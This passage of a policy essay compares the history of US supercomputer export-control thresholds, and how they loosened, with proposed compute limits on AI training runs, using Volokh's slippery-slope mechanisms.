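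A compromise may also collapse because it is hard to administer, as Volokh explains in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*. His example is American obscenity law, where the Supreme Court came within one vote of dropping the restrictions, partly because the test was so hard to apply. The computer rules had a similar compromise between 1996 and 2000, when the threshold in tier 3 countries depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian, and exporters had to find out which. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress then made exporters notify the government before such sales. In August 2000 the government dropped the distinction and set a single, higher threshold for both kinds of buyer.

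Volokh points out in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* that a decision can also change who has influence over the next one. Computer makers lost sales under the export rules, and as they grew they became better at arguing for looser ones. The AI industry, by contrast, might not always push for a higher threshold, because a company already licensed to run a giant cluster could gain from rules that burden smaller rivals.

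People who would be content with a modest rule may oppose it because they fear these mechanisms will lead to a worse one. Volokh, in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, treats this as a loss to everyone if the modest rule was the best outcome. A permanent legal exemption for home computers would reassure some of these people. The history of export controls would not reassure many, because the controls were never aimed at the people at home whom they left alone.

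### Whether a safety rule would be relaxed as readily

The export controls were meant to keep the United States ahead, a goal that officials could give up gradually. Goodman and colleagues considered the controls successful even when they only made a rival spend more and wait longer. Even if China could buy a 28,000 MTOPS machine, American laboratories still had faster ones. The Stanford authors thought it almost inevitable that an adversary would one day use an American computer to design a weapon that harmed Americans, but they accepted that the threshold would have to rise as faster machines became impossible to control.

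Someone who believes that a single training run could kill everybody can't reason that way. MIRI's researchers think that being ahead of a dangerous model is no protection, so they would treat an increase in L as a reason to look for smaller clusters. Plan A is in between because it could tolerate some hidden chips, but only while their share stays small.

The timing also helped the computer industry. The biggest increases came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when officials had less to fear from exports and more interest in trade. Fear still led to tighter rules in those years, as it did after the sales to Russian nuclear laboratories, but the new duty to notify applied only to powerful machines. In 2022, with China the main worry, the government imposed strict new limits on AI chips. The record therefore shows what governments do about a failing line when the danger seems to be receding,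 but not what they would do after a disaster caused by a model trained on a small cluster.

The export controls are a fairly good guide to laws that mostly require reports and tests. European governments have already pressed for a higher compute threshold, for much the same commercial reasons that American computer makers gave in the 1990s. A worldwide ban would be harder to loosen, even if its supporters became less afraid, because the parties would have to agree on each change. In 1993, the United States needed Japan's agreement to raise the supercomputer threshold from 195 MTOPS. It wanted 2,000 but had to settle for 1,500.
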